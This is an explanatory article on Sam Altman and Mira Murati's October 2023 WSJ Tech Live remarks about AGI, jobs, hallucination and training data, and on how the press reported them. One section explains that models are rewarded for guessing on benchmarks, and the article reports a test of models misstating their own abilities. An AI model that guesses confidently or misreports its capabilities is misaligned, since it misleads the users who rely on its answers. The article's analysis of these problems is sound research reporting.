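# Sam Altman and Mira Murati on AGI and its risks at WSJ Tech Live, October 2023

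## The interview and the record of what was said

On 17 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, appeared together at the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference in Laguna Beach, California. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's senior personal technology columnist, interviewed them for nearly an hour about artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's next models, jobs, training data, safety, and the bonds people form with chatbots. A month later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. According to Fortune, it was clear after five days that Altman would get the job back.

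### OpenAI and its two executives in October 2023

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab to build general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity. He was also president of Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, from 2014 to 2019, according to the speaker's biography for Stanford's *The Possibilities of AI*. Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, when few people outside the field had heard of it and shortly before it became a business. She became chief technology officer in May 2022. By the spring of 2023 she led the research, product and safety teams, according to Techlife News' *Q&A* (2023). Fast Company described her as leading OpenAI's strategy of testing its tools in public. *Who is Mira Murati?* (Robison and Lev-Ram, 2023), published twelve days before the interview, credited her with a crucial part in the company's rise. She has since left OpenAI, and in June 2026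 she spoke at a Bloomberg conference as co-founder and chief executive of another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab (Bloomberg Live, *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter*, 2026).

The products under discussion were new. OpenAI had opened DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to the public in September 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. GPT-4, its leading language model, came out in March 2023, and DALL-E 3 was just reaching users. OpenAI had not released GPT-5, and neither executive would say how far along it was. Two days after the interview, news came out that OpenAI was considering a share sale that would value the company at $86 billion, about three times its valuation six months earlier.

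AGI usually means an AI that can do most things a person can, unlike a program built for one task such as chess or translation. Lanz (2023), in *Ghost in the Machine*, an article for the news site Decrypt, described it as AI with the adaptability and common sense of a person. There is no agreed test for it. On stage, Murati defined it in terms of work, as a system able to "generalize across many domains that would be equivalent to human work". That wording comes from Stern's column about the interview, which the site OODA Loop reposted.

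### The recording and the accounts of it

The Journal filmed the conversation and put the video online, so anyone with an hour to spare can check what the two executives said. Every other record is at least one step away from the stage. In rough order of authority, they run:

1. The Journal's video. AIPressRoom's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and CTO Mira Murati on the Future* reproduced its description, which lists the next GPT models, human relationships with AI, and fears about safety, liability and work.
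2. Two Journal podcast episodes. The Wall Street Journal's *Tech Live 2023* (2023) went out the next morning with Julie Chang as host. The paper made the other, The Wall Street Journal's *A Conversation with OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Mira Murati*, with the podcast company Gimlet. Podcast producers cut and frame their material, which is why these rank below the video.
3. Stern's column. She asked the questions, but the column is short, with a handful of direct quotations and a good deal of her own summary.
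4. The Journal's report of 23 October. The trade site PYMNTS relayed its main quotations the following day.
5. Accounts by other outlets, chiefly Bloomberg, Fortune and The Decoder, a German-based site that covers AI.

The Journal also ran an earlier news story on that Tuesday's sessions as a whole. Slashdot's *Tech Leaders Say AI Will Change What It Means* (2023) preserves an extract, which is worth reading alongside the report of 23 October.

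No transcript of the video seems to have been published, so the quotations in circulation come from press reports, which do not always agree on the wording. The quotations in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* are probably the closest to the recording. The site embedded the video under its article and kept verbal clutter that a reporter would not reconstruct from notes, as in Altman's summary of how people now regard models like GPT-4, "it's like a nice little chatbot or whatever".

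A few phrases appear in more than one account, which makes them more reliable. Fortune and the Journal's report of 23 October both quote Altman as saying of job losses, "I'm not afraid of that at all". His term "person-ness", for what a chatbot should not have, appears in both Stern's column and the Journal's description of its podcast. Other statements have only one source. Murati's answer on whether GPT-5 would stop making things up ("It's unknown, it's research") comes from The Decoder, and her account of OpenAI's safety measures comes from the Journal's report, as relayed by PYMNTS.

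### How the remarks changed in the retelling

The largest distortion is the ten-year time frame in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Executives Say AI Will Be Able to Do Any Job* (2023). Its headline ended with "Within 10 Years", and its first sentence attributed to Altman and Murati the view that AI would be able to do "any job a human can do" in that time. The finance blog Climateer Investing reposted the story under the same headline and added the comment "Quite a claim."

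Altman and Murati did not forecast that AGI would do everyone's job within ten years. None of the quotations PYMNTS printed under its headline contains a date. Stern, who had asked them about timing, wrote that they would not give her "concrete timing" for AGI. She then wrote, "Maybe within the next 10 years?" The Decoder instead applied the ten years to defining AGI, paraphrasing Altman as saying that the technology was getting close enough to OpenAI's idea of AGI that people would have to agree on a definition within the next ten years, if not sooner.

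The error may not have started with PYMNTS, which cited the Journal's report of 23 October for the claim. The Journal itself could have compressed what was said between Stern's column and the later write-up. Either way, the column and The Decoder's paraphrase are closer to the original interview than the headline is, and both are evidence against it.

Earlier the same day at the conference, Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm was among OpenAI's first backers, did make a ten-year forecast about jobs. He said that within ten years AI would be capable of doing "80% of 80%" of the jobs that exist now, and gave physicians and accountants as examples. Taken literally, that is four fifths of the work in four fifths of occupations, or about 64% of all work if the occupations are of equal size. The Slashdot extract shows that the Journal's first news story put Khosla's forecast next to Altman's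 comments on jobs, so somebody may later have confused the two.

A mix-up with Khosla is possible, but nothing so far supports it. PYMNTS did not mention Khosla, did not use the 80% figure, and cited a different Journal article. Fortune quoted Altman and Khosla in neighbouring paragraphs that December and did not confuse them. In October 2023, the month of the interview, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, also predicted AGI within ten years, a forecast that *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the site Techstrong, repeats from Reuters. Altman's remark about a definition and Stern's "maybe" are enough to explain the headline.

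Lanz's Decrypt article contains a doubtful quotation in which Altman says that future models might need less training data, "focusing more on their reasoning capabilities". The wording does not sound much like speech. Stern, The Decoder and PYMNTS all paraphrase the same point, and the words The Decoder does quote are plainer: "What really will matter in the future is particularly valuable data." The Decrypt line is probably a paraphrase printed as a quotation.

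Murati's definition exists in two versions. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman dispels fears about AGI* (2023) quoted her as describing one system that can "generalise across a lot of digital domains of human work". Stern's version lacks the word "digital". With that word, a system that could do office work but could not lay bricks or nurse a patient might qualify. Most likely, both versions are accurate. Each account also has Murati promising "a lot of productivity and economic value", so Stern and The Indian Express were apparently quoting different sentences of one answer, with Stern's the broader of the two. The Decoder's paraphrase, in which AGI would "take over" human work in many areas, is stronger than either.

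Press reports differ on which images OpenAI's detector covers. Murati said that OpenAI was testing a "99% reliable" tool for spotting AI-made pictures. Bloomberg corrected its story about the tool, and the corrected version, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says New Tool Will Detect Images Made by Dall-E* (2023), limits it to images from OpenAI's own DALL-E 3. On 24 October, PYMNTS was still describing a technology "almost 99% reliable in detecting AI-generated images", with no mention of DALL-E. Only the video can show whether Murati left out the limit on stage or reporters dropped it.

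An accurate quotation can mislead because of where it is cut. In the Journal's report of 23 October, Altman follows "I'm not afraid of that at all" by calling the upheaval in jobs good, "the way of progress", and promising "new and better jobs". *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023), Fortune's report from the conference, follows the same sentence with his warning that society must confront "the speed at which this is going to happen". In the Journal's earlier news story, Altman also said that the changes would hit some people harder than others, and that "we are really going to have to do something about this transition". He evidently said all of this, but he sounds rather more worried in Fortune's report than in the Journal's report of 23 October.

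The remark about chatbots changed in a similar way. In Stern's column, Altman was talking about the product. He said personality was fine, but "it's important that it's not person-ness", and OpenAI had avoided giving ChatGPT a human name for that reason. In an Instagram caption the next day, The Wall Street Journal (2023) wrote that he said people should not confuse AI with humans. The caption shifts the responsibility from the company that designs the chatbot to the person using it.

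The Decoder's headline has a smaller error. It says that ChatGPT would have passed for AGI ten years earlier, but Altman was talking about GPT-4 or GPT-5, and said only that "a lot of people" would have considered it AGI.

Jones also brought up Altman's remarks at the same conference in 2014, when Altman thought computers were "nowhere near" being any good at cases that needed judgment, creativity or empathy. In 2023 Altman told the audience that creativity had turned out to be "easier for AI than people thought", and admitted that ten years earlier he would not have predicted GPT-4. His forecasts and Murati's are worth checking individually.

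### The claims to check

| Speaker | Claim | Source | Can it be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | AGI can "generalize across many domains that would be equivalent to human work" | Stern's column, via OODA Loop | It is a definition; AI systems can be measured against it |
| Altman | People will need to agree on a definition of AGI within a decade, if not sooner (paraphrase) | The Decoder | Yes, by 2033 |
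| Altman and Murati, as reported | AI will be able to do any job within ten years (paraphrase, with no quotation behind it) | PYMNTS | Yes, but it is doubtful that they said it |
| Altman | AI will change work faster than earlier technological revolutions did (paraphrase) | Stern's column, via OODA Loop | Yes, with employment data, though slowly |
| Altman | "we'll find new and better jobs" | Journal report, via PYMNTS | Partly; he set no date |
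| Altman | Better reasoning will reduce the need for training data (paraphrase) | The Decoder | Yes, against how later models were trained |
| Murati | Whether GPT-5 will stop hallucinating: "It's unknown, it's research" | The Decoder | Yes, now that GPT-5 is out |
| Murati | The DALL-E 3 image detector is "99% reliable" | Bloomberg Law | Yes, if the error rates are public |
| Murati | The first safety measure is "rolling out the technology and slowly making contact with reality" | Journal report, via PYMNTS | Partly, against OpenAI's later releases |
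| Altman | For a chatbot, "it's important that it's not person-ness" | Stern's column, via OODA Loop | It is a value judgment; OpenAI's products can be compared with it |

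## AGI: its definition, its date and its effect on work

Whether AGI has arrived, or will arrive by 2033, depends mostly on how the term is defined. On stage, Murati defined it as a system that generalises across "many domains" and is "equivalent to human work". Her definition doesn't specify which domains count, whose work, or how good the work has to be.

### What "equivalent to human work" leaves open

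Murati said "many domains", not all, and didn't specify how many. If she meant only digital domains, as The Indian Express's version of her answer suggests, AGI by her definition would not require robots.

"Human work" could mean the work of a typical employee or of the best person in a field. The Decoder paraphrased Altman, in the same interview, as expecting AI to take over average services first, while human experts still outperformed machines in their own fields. That stage could count as AGI if the standard is a typical employee, but not if it is the best person in the field.

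Murati's sentence also fits both a system that matches people at single tasks and one that matches them at a whole job. A tax preparer fills in forms, but also chases clients for missing receipts, notices when a figure looks wrong, and answers for mistakes. Filling in the forms as well as the preparer does is much easier than doing the whole job as well for a season.

OpenAI's charter, which states its mission, has an older definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This is mostly harder to satisfy than Murati's definition, because the systems have to work on their own and beat people, instead of matching them, at most valuable work. It is easier in one respect. Murati described a single system that generalises, so a large collection of specialised programs might count as AGI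 under the charter but not under her definition.

Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, counts as AGI depends on the definition. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reports that the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game in a video demonstration, and that OpenAI said it could also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. These tasks span many domains, all digital, so Astra has a decent claim to be AGI in Murati's sense if "equivalent" refers to tasks. If it refers to whole jobs, the question is still open, because Fried cautioned that nobody yet knew how well Astra would do such work in the real world without critical errors. A handful of software demonstrations is not nearly enough to meet the charter's standard of "most economically valuable work", much of which is physical.

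### GPT-4 and the goalposts

Altman said that GPT-4 would have passed for AGI ten years earlier, and he welcomed the rise in people's standards. "I think it's great that the goalposts keep getting moved," he said, because it made OpenAI work harder. The Decoder connected this with the "AI effect", the idea that people stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the effect by defining AI as whatever nobody has done yet.

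But people can also have good reasons to make their test for AGI harder. In 2013, it was reasonable to guess that a program able to converse sensibly on almost any subject could also do an office job, though no such program existed yet. GPT-4 could converse that well but still couldn't do the job, so people who changed their test after seeing this had learned that conversation was a poor test. Altman and Murati did not treat GPT-4 as AGI either, since both spoke of AGI as still to come.

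Altman has also changed his standard for AGI. *Altman* (Keegan, 2025) summarises a January 2025 Bloomberg interview in which he wondered whether AGI had to match the best people in a field or the 98th percentile, and how autonomous it had to be. He had no precise answers, but suggested that many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if you could hire it as a remote employee and it was a great software engineer. That standard is higher than "equivalent to human work" but much narrower, since it covers a single profession.

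### What Altman and Murati said later

Altman has talked about AGI so often since 2023 that he can be quoted on almost any side of the question. These are the statements that matter most for the date:

- December 2024: AGI would arrive "sooner than most people" thought and would "matter much less". The second phrase appears in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'*, an article from The Verge.
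- January 2025: On his blog Altman wrote that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He did not specify which traditional understanding he had in mind, as the Substack writer enlightenedspectator points out. To Bloomberg he predicted AGI during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029, while calling it "a very sloppy term", a phrase that PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* picked out. Two weeks later, with rumours spreading that OpenAI already had it, he posted: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, reported the post.
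- September 2025: He expected, by 2030, "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", in a forecast that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune.
- October 2025: OpenAI's goal was now an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Altman preferred to define that "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.
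- Early 2026: At an Indian event, Express Adda, he called AGI "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off". "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought," he added, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* records.
- 2026, to Forbes: "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days later he took it back: "I meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one." AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". Both remarks are in The Verge's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.
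- July 2026: AGI was very close, and the model GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to a Chinese account of a podcast by 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. On another podcast that month he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI surpasses people.
- Around the start of September 2026: AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term". This comes from Hermes (2026), in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, a blog post by a language model that lists the Guardian among its sources, so the exact words need some caution. At a preview of Astra he expected the model to invent things that mattered, which he called "a very AGI-like thing", Axios reported.
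- 1 December 2026: The newest statement that can be found, from an Amazon Web Services conference in Las Vegas. OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and progress would keep accelerating through 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, objected to the singularity remark. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said that OpenAI's models were still pursuing tasks people had assigned and were not setting their own goals. That is a fair point about the singularity, but it does not bear on AGI as Murati or the charter defines it, because a system can do most jobs without choosing which ones to do.

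Murati has said much less on the subject. In December 2024, a few months after leaving OpenAI, she told WIRED that she was optimistic about continued progress towards AGI. She does not seem to have publicly predicted a date for it since.

Both the forecast and the definition of AGI changed. Altman would not name a date in October 2023, but in January 2025 he named one within four years, and by early 2026 he was surprised at the speed of progress.

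But Altman's idea of AGI became more modest over the same period. In 2023 he called it "the best tool humanity has yet created" and expected it to solve unsolvable problems, according to Stern's column on OODA Loop. By January 2025 he expected superintelligence, which he described as "dramatically more capable than even AGI", to fill most of that role. This helps explain his prediction that AGI would come sooner and matter less, since a more modest AGI would arrive earlier and have a smaller effect.

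The looser definition contributed more to the launch of Astra than the faster progress did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He did not claim in these remarks that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

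### The contract with Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on how AGI was defined. According to a January 2025 article in The Verge, OpenAI's exclusivity deals with Microsoft, its main investor, were to last until OpenAI officially declared that it had achieved AGI. A less demanding definition would have let OpenAI end the deals sooner. The Verge noted that Altman's habit of playing AGI down might therefore work in OpenAI's favour.

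Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was losing money at the time, so this would have put AGI a long way off. The definition also has very little to do with Murati's, because a system's profits depend on how many people buy it and at what price, however general it is.

Keegan reported that the two companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 to renegotiate their $13 billion partnership. The agreement that followed in October required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. When reporters at the Astra briefing asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), which quotes the exchange from The New Stack, concludes that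 AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI has nothing to lose by using it. Siegler is probably right about the incentive, because a declaration of AGI in 2024 would have set off a dispute with OpenAI's biggest backer, and by September 2026 that risk was gone.

### Where the ten-year remark stands

By 5 December 2026, about 31% of the ten years had passed. How accurate the remark has been so far depends on which version of it one uses.

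One version of the forecast is that AGI will arrive by October 2033. Two accounts of the interview weakly support it. Stern wrote "Maybe within the next 10 years?" without attributing it to either guest, and PYMNTS reported that both executives expected AGI in that time but quoted neither of them giving the date. Settling the question would require fixing a definition in advance and then testing whole jobs. For instance, a system could do several months of real work in a broad sample of occupations, with employers grading the results without knowing who did the work. The forecast has arguably come true already under Murati's definition, applied to digital tasks, but not under the charter's. Nearly seven years remain, however, and Altman's expectations have only moved earlier.

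In The Decoder's version of Altman's prediction, people will have to agree on a definition of AGI within the decade. That would come true if the leading companies or a law adopted a single definition and used it. So far, the companies are moving away from a shared definition. Altman has replaced the question with a goal about automated researchers, Brockman calls the concept spiritual, and the one contract that gave two large companies a reason to agree on a meaning no longer depends on it. Altman may have been right that a definition was needed, but that need may not lead people to agree on one.

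The remaining claim, that AI will be able to do any job by 2033, rests on the PYMNTS headline and first sentence. A single job that AI still cannot do in October 2033 would refute it. Altman's other remarks are hard to reconcile with it. In 2023 he expected human experts to stay ahead, and in early 2026 he said AI would barely affect some kinds of work. AI cannot do nursing or plumbing until robots have a mass breakthrough like ChatGPT's for chatbots, which Altman thought in July 2026 was still two to three years away.

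### Jobs: what AI can do and what employers have changed

On stage, Murati said AI was "certainly going to lead to a lot of disruption in the workforce" and could increase inequality, though it could also raise productivity and creativity. Altman also expected upheaval, but promised "new and better jobs". According to Jones, he also said that about half of all jobs become irrelevant or change completely every century or so, and that the real problem this time was speed.

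If half of all jobs are lost or transformed over a century, about 0.7% of the remaining old jobs go each year, which is slow enough for retirement and schooling to absorb most of the change. If the same change took ten years, the rate would be about 6.7% a year, and many people would have to change occupation in mid-career.

Altman's figure is plausible as a description of the past, and may be low. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But a new title does not necessarily mean that an old job vanished, and these titles appeared over 78 years.

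The best evidence against the speed claim now comes from Altman himself. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, he recalled expecting GPT-4 to upend the software industry almost at once, but it did not. He said the economy has enormous inertia and everyone had been too optimistic about timing, according to 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a digest on the Chinese business site Huxiu. People kept buying from the same companies and working in the same way. He was glad of the inertia because it makes the transition smoother.

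Altman included himself. A second Huxiu (虎嗅网) article, *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), describes him still opening emails, copying and pasting, and keeping to-do lists by hand, although OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could do it for him. This is his impression, not employment data, but the admission is more believable because he sells the technology and has good reason to describe its uptake as fast.

Employment studies from 2025 suggest that AI has had a small effect overall and a larger one on young workers. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT came out, they could rule out average effects larger than 1% on either.

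*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

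These results are compatible because an employer that stops hiring juniors and keeps everyone else leaves average pay and hours among its existing staff almost unchanged. The American study compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year for technology companies cannot easily explain the whole gap. Other causes, such as a correction after the hiring boom of 2021, may account for some of it. If the pattern holds, Murati was right to mention inequality, and the inequality to watch is between people who already have a career and those trying to start one.

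Layoffs are a weaker guide, because the figures depend on the reasons employers choose to give, and blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming falling sales. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, found that American employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million cuts in 2025, or under 5%. Its count also leaves out jobs that employers never advertise. All three sets of figures predate Astra and the other agents of late 2026, so they are better evidence of the effect of chatbots and early coding tools than of the effect of AGI.

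Altman still expects large job losses. "Big categories of jobs AI is just going to completely obsolete," he said at Express Adda, half a year before he talked about inertia. Both remarks can be true because the first is about what AI will be able to do and the second is about how quickly companies reorganise.

His case for better jobs is weaker. He gave the example of graphic design. The Decoder reports him saying that AI can easily replace simple commissions, such as birthday invitations, while the price of human-made art keeps rising. But rising prices do not show that artists have more work, since they could equally result from a few well-known artists charging more while the people who used to design the invitations have to find other work. He does not expect more leisure either. According to 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, he said in July 2026 that the four-hour working week had never come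 and that people would be busier in a world with superintelligence.

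## Predictions about the next models and about detecting AI images

At Tech Live, Altman and Murati also discussed how often the next models would make things up, what data they would need, whether they could beat human experts, and how well OpenAI could recognise AI-made pictures. OpenAI and others have since measured all four.

### Whether GPT-5 would stop making things up

When Stern asked whether GPT-5 would stop stating falsehoods, Murati answered "Maybe", then "Let's see". She said OpenAI had made a lot of progress with GPT-4 but was "not where we need to be", according to a Bloomberg report that the South African news site Daily Maverick reposted. Her answer was too noncommittal to be proved wrong, but GPT-5 still made things up, and so do its successors.

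OpenAI tested the GPT-5 family on thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the replies. The company published the results in December 2025 in OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* gives these rates from it, for the versions that reason before they answer:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Replies with at least one major error |
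|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rates for whole replies are higher because a reply usually contains several claims. If each claim has a 1.1% chance of being wrong, a reply with seven claims has about a 7% chance of containing an error.

The 40% in AIgazine's headline is roughly right only when GPT-5.2 is compared with GPT-5.1, which did worse than GPT-5. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the rate of wrong claims fell by about 27% and the share of replies with a major error fell by about 21%.

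OpenAI's figures for its 2026 models are harder to compare. OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, an online catalogue of public claims. Without the starting rate, that could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page lists a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test probably measured how often a model makes false claims about its own abilities, so the score would not be comparable with GPT-5.2's lower rate of 0.8%. OpenAI put the score among its alignment results and described a "capability-hallucination evaluation". It also said Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its capabilities, which fits the fall from 12.2% to 4.2%.

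Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page and found that this score also changed, from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. If so, the noise is about as large as the score itself. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how many items the test contained.

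A separate test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is better evidence about factual accuracy. OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and checked whether Astra made the same error or any other. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially at settings that left it little time to reason. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually likely to produce errors, so the error rates don't reflect everyday use. The test may also favour new models. If many of the flagged errors were Sol's, a new model that was no more accurate could still score better because it makes its mistakes on other questions.

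It is unclear whether the improvement has continued. On the day GPT-6.2 came out, *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reported that developers were seeing more hallucinations. First-day impressions are weak evidence and don't outweigh the GPT-5.2 and Astra results.

### OpenAI's explanation of hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors work at OpenAI, offers a two-part explanation. The first part shows that pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate the statistics of an enormous body of text, produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true.

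Their argument compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Suppose half the statements in a test are true and half are random, plausible errors. A language model can take this test without further training: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The authors then prove that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

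Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate on the recognition test, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong statements. δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and the paper argues that it is small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. So a model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will get roughly 20% or more wrong when it writes its own statements.

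Some facts have no pattern to learn. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is better than zero. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

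They want the field to change how its main tests are scored, because adding a few hallucination tests would not remove the incentive to guess. A year later, OpenAI's launch page for Astra still consisted mostly of scores for tasks completed or questions answered, with one line on hallucination.

An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counts any statement outside the range of the source documents as a hallucination, even if it is true, according to the theoretical paper *Innovation* (2026). Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" by stating a correct fact that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper mostly avoids this problem by treating hallucinations as plausible falsehoods.

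Hallucination still isn't inevitable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never make anything up. But that model would be useless, and getting a model to abstain only when it should is difficult, so Murati was right to call this research.

### Less training data, or better data

Altman's prediction about data was partly a reply to publishers who object to AI companies training on their work. According to PYMNTS, he said the debate would soon shift because models would need less data as they learned to reason. "Particularly valuable data" would be what mattered. His evidence was that people learn from much less data than machines do. The Decoder quotes him calling this an "existential proof", but he presumably meant an existence proof, which shows that something is possible without necessarily showing how to do it.

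AI models learn from far more words than people do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 270,000 times as many words. Children also learn from sight, touch and other people, so comparing word counts alone somewhat overstates the gap.

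The reasoning models that Altman anticipated learn partly from their own attempts at problems. OpenAI describes its method only in outline: reinforcement learning teaches the model to write a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The Chinese company DeepSeek published more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In simplified form, its method works like this:

1. Start with a model that has already learned from ordinary text.
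2. Give it a problem with an answer that a program can check, such as a maths question or a coding task.
3. Let it write several attempts, including the steps that lead to each answer.
4. Score the attempts and compare each score with the average for that problem.
5. Adjust the model to make the better attempts more likely, then repeat with other problems.

This training method doesn't require people to write out worked solutions. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained this way, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. This improvement is good evidence for Altman's view that better reasoning can make up for a shortage of human text, at least in subjects where a program can check the answer.

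But training sets have not shrunk, at least among companies that publish the sizes. Meta used 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 in 2023 and over 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. Alibaba doubled its total from 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 to 36 trillion for Qwen3. OpenAI also still collects text from the web. Its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists data from third parties and from the company's own web crawler, GPTBot, among its sources.

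Altman could reply that models need less data than before to reach a given level of ability, and that companies use more because they want more capable models. That may well be true, but it does little for publishers, because companies still crawl their sites.

The claim about valuable data has held up better. For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, picked 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and trained a Qwen2.5 model on those 1,000 with worked solutions. It solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems, against 37% for a version trained on 1,000 random questions and 53% for one trained on all 59,000. The competition has only 30 problems, so careful selection added four correct answers, and the other 58,000 questions added one more.

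But the model had already learned from Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens before it was trained on the 1,000 questions, and the worked solutions came from one of Google's reasoning models. Altman was largely right about the value of good data, but if he meant that companies would use less data, he has so far been wrong.

### Creativity and human experts

In 2014, Altman said that computers lacked judgment, creativity and empathy, and gave the example of a "computer doctor" that could only "out-crunch the numbers". Jones quotes him calling this division of labour between people and computers "the optimistic view". By 2023, Altman no longer held that computers lacked creativity.

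He was right to, at least for ordinary readers. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked people to tell well-known poets' poems from ChatGPT's imitations. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and rated the imitations more highly. They were not poetry experts, who might have done better. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the resulting stories more creative, but the stories were also more alike.

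Altman's view that human experts would stay ahead of machines is harder to interpret, because The Decoder paraphrases it without a time limit. In the same paraphrase, AI takes over average services "initially", so he may have been describing a stage rather than a permanent limit. Three months later, at Davos, someone asked him what people would still do better than AI. Hetzner (2024), in *ChatGPT’s creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better*, found his answer unconvincing.

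In October 2023 the claim was true on at least one good test. The following month Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant subject got 65% right, and GPT-4 got 39%. Astra now scores 96% on the Diamond subset of those questions. The subset is not identical to the full test, but that hardly explains the large gap between GPT-4's score and Astra's.

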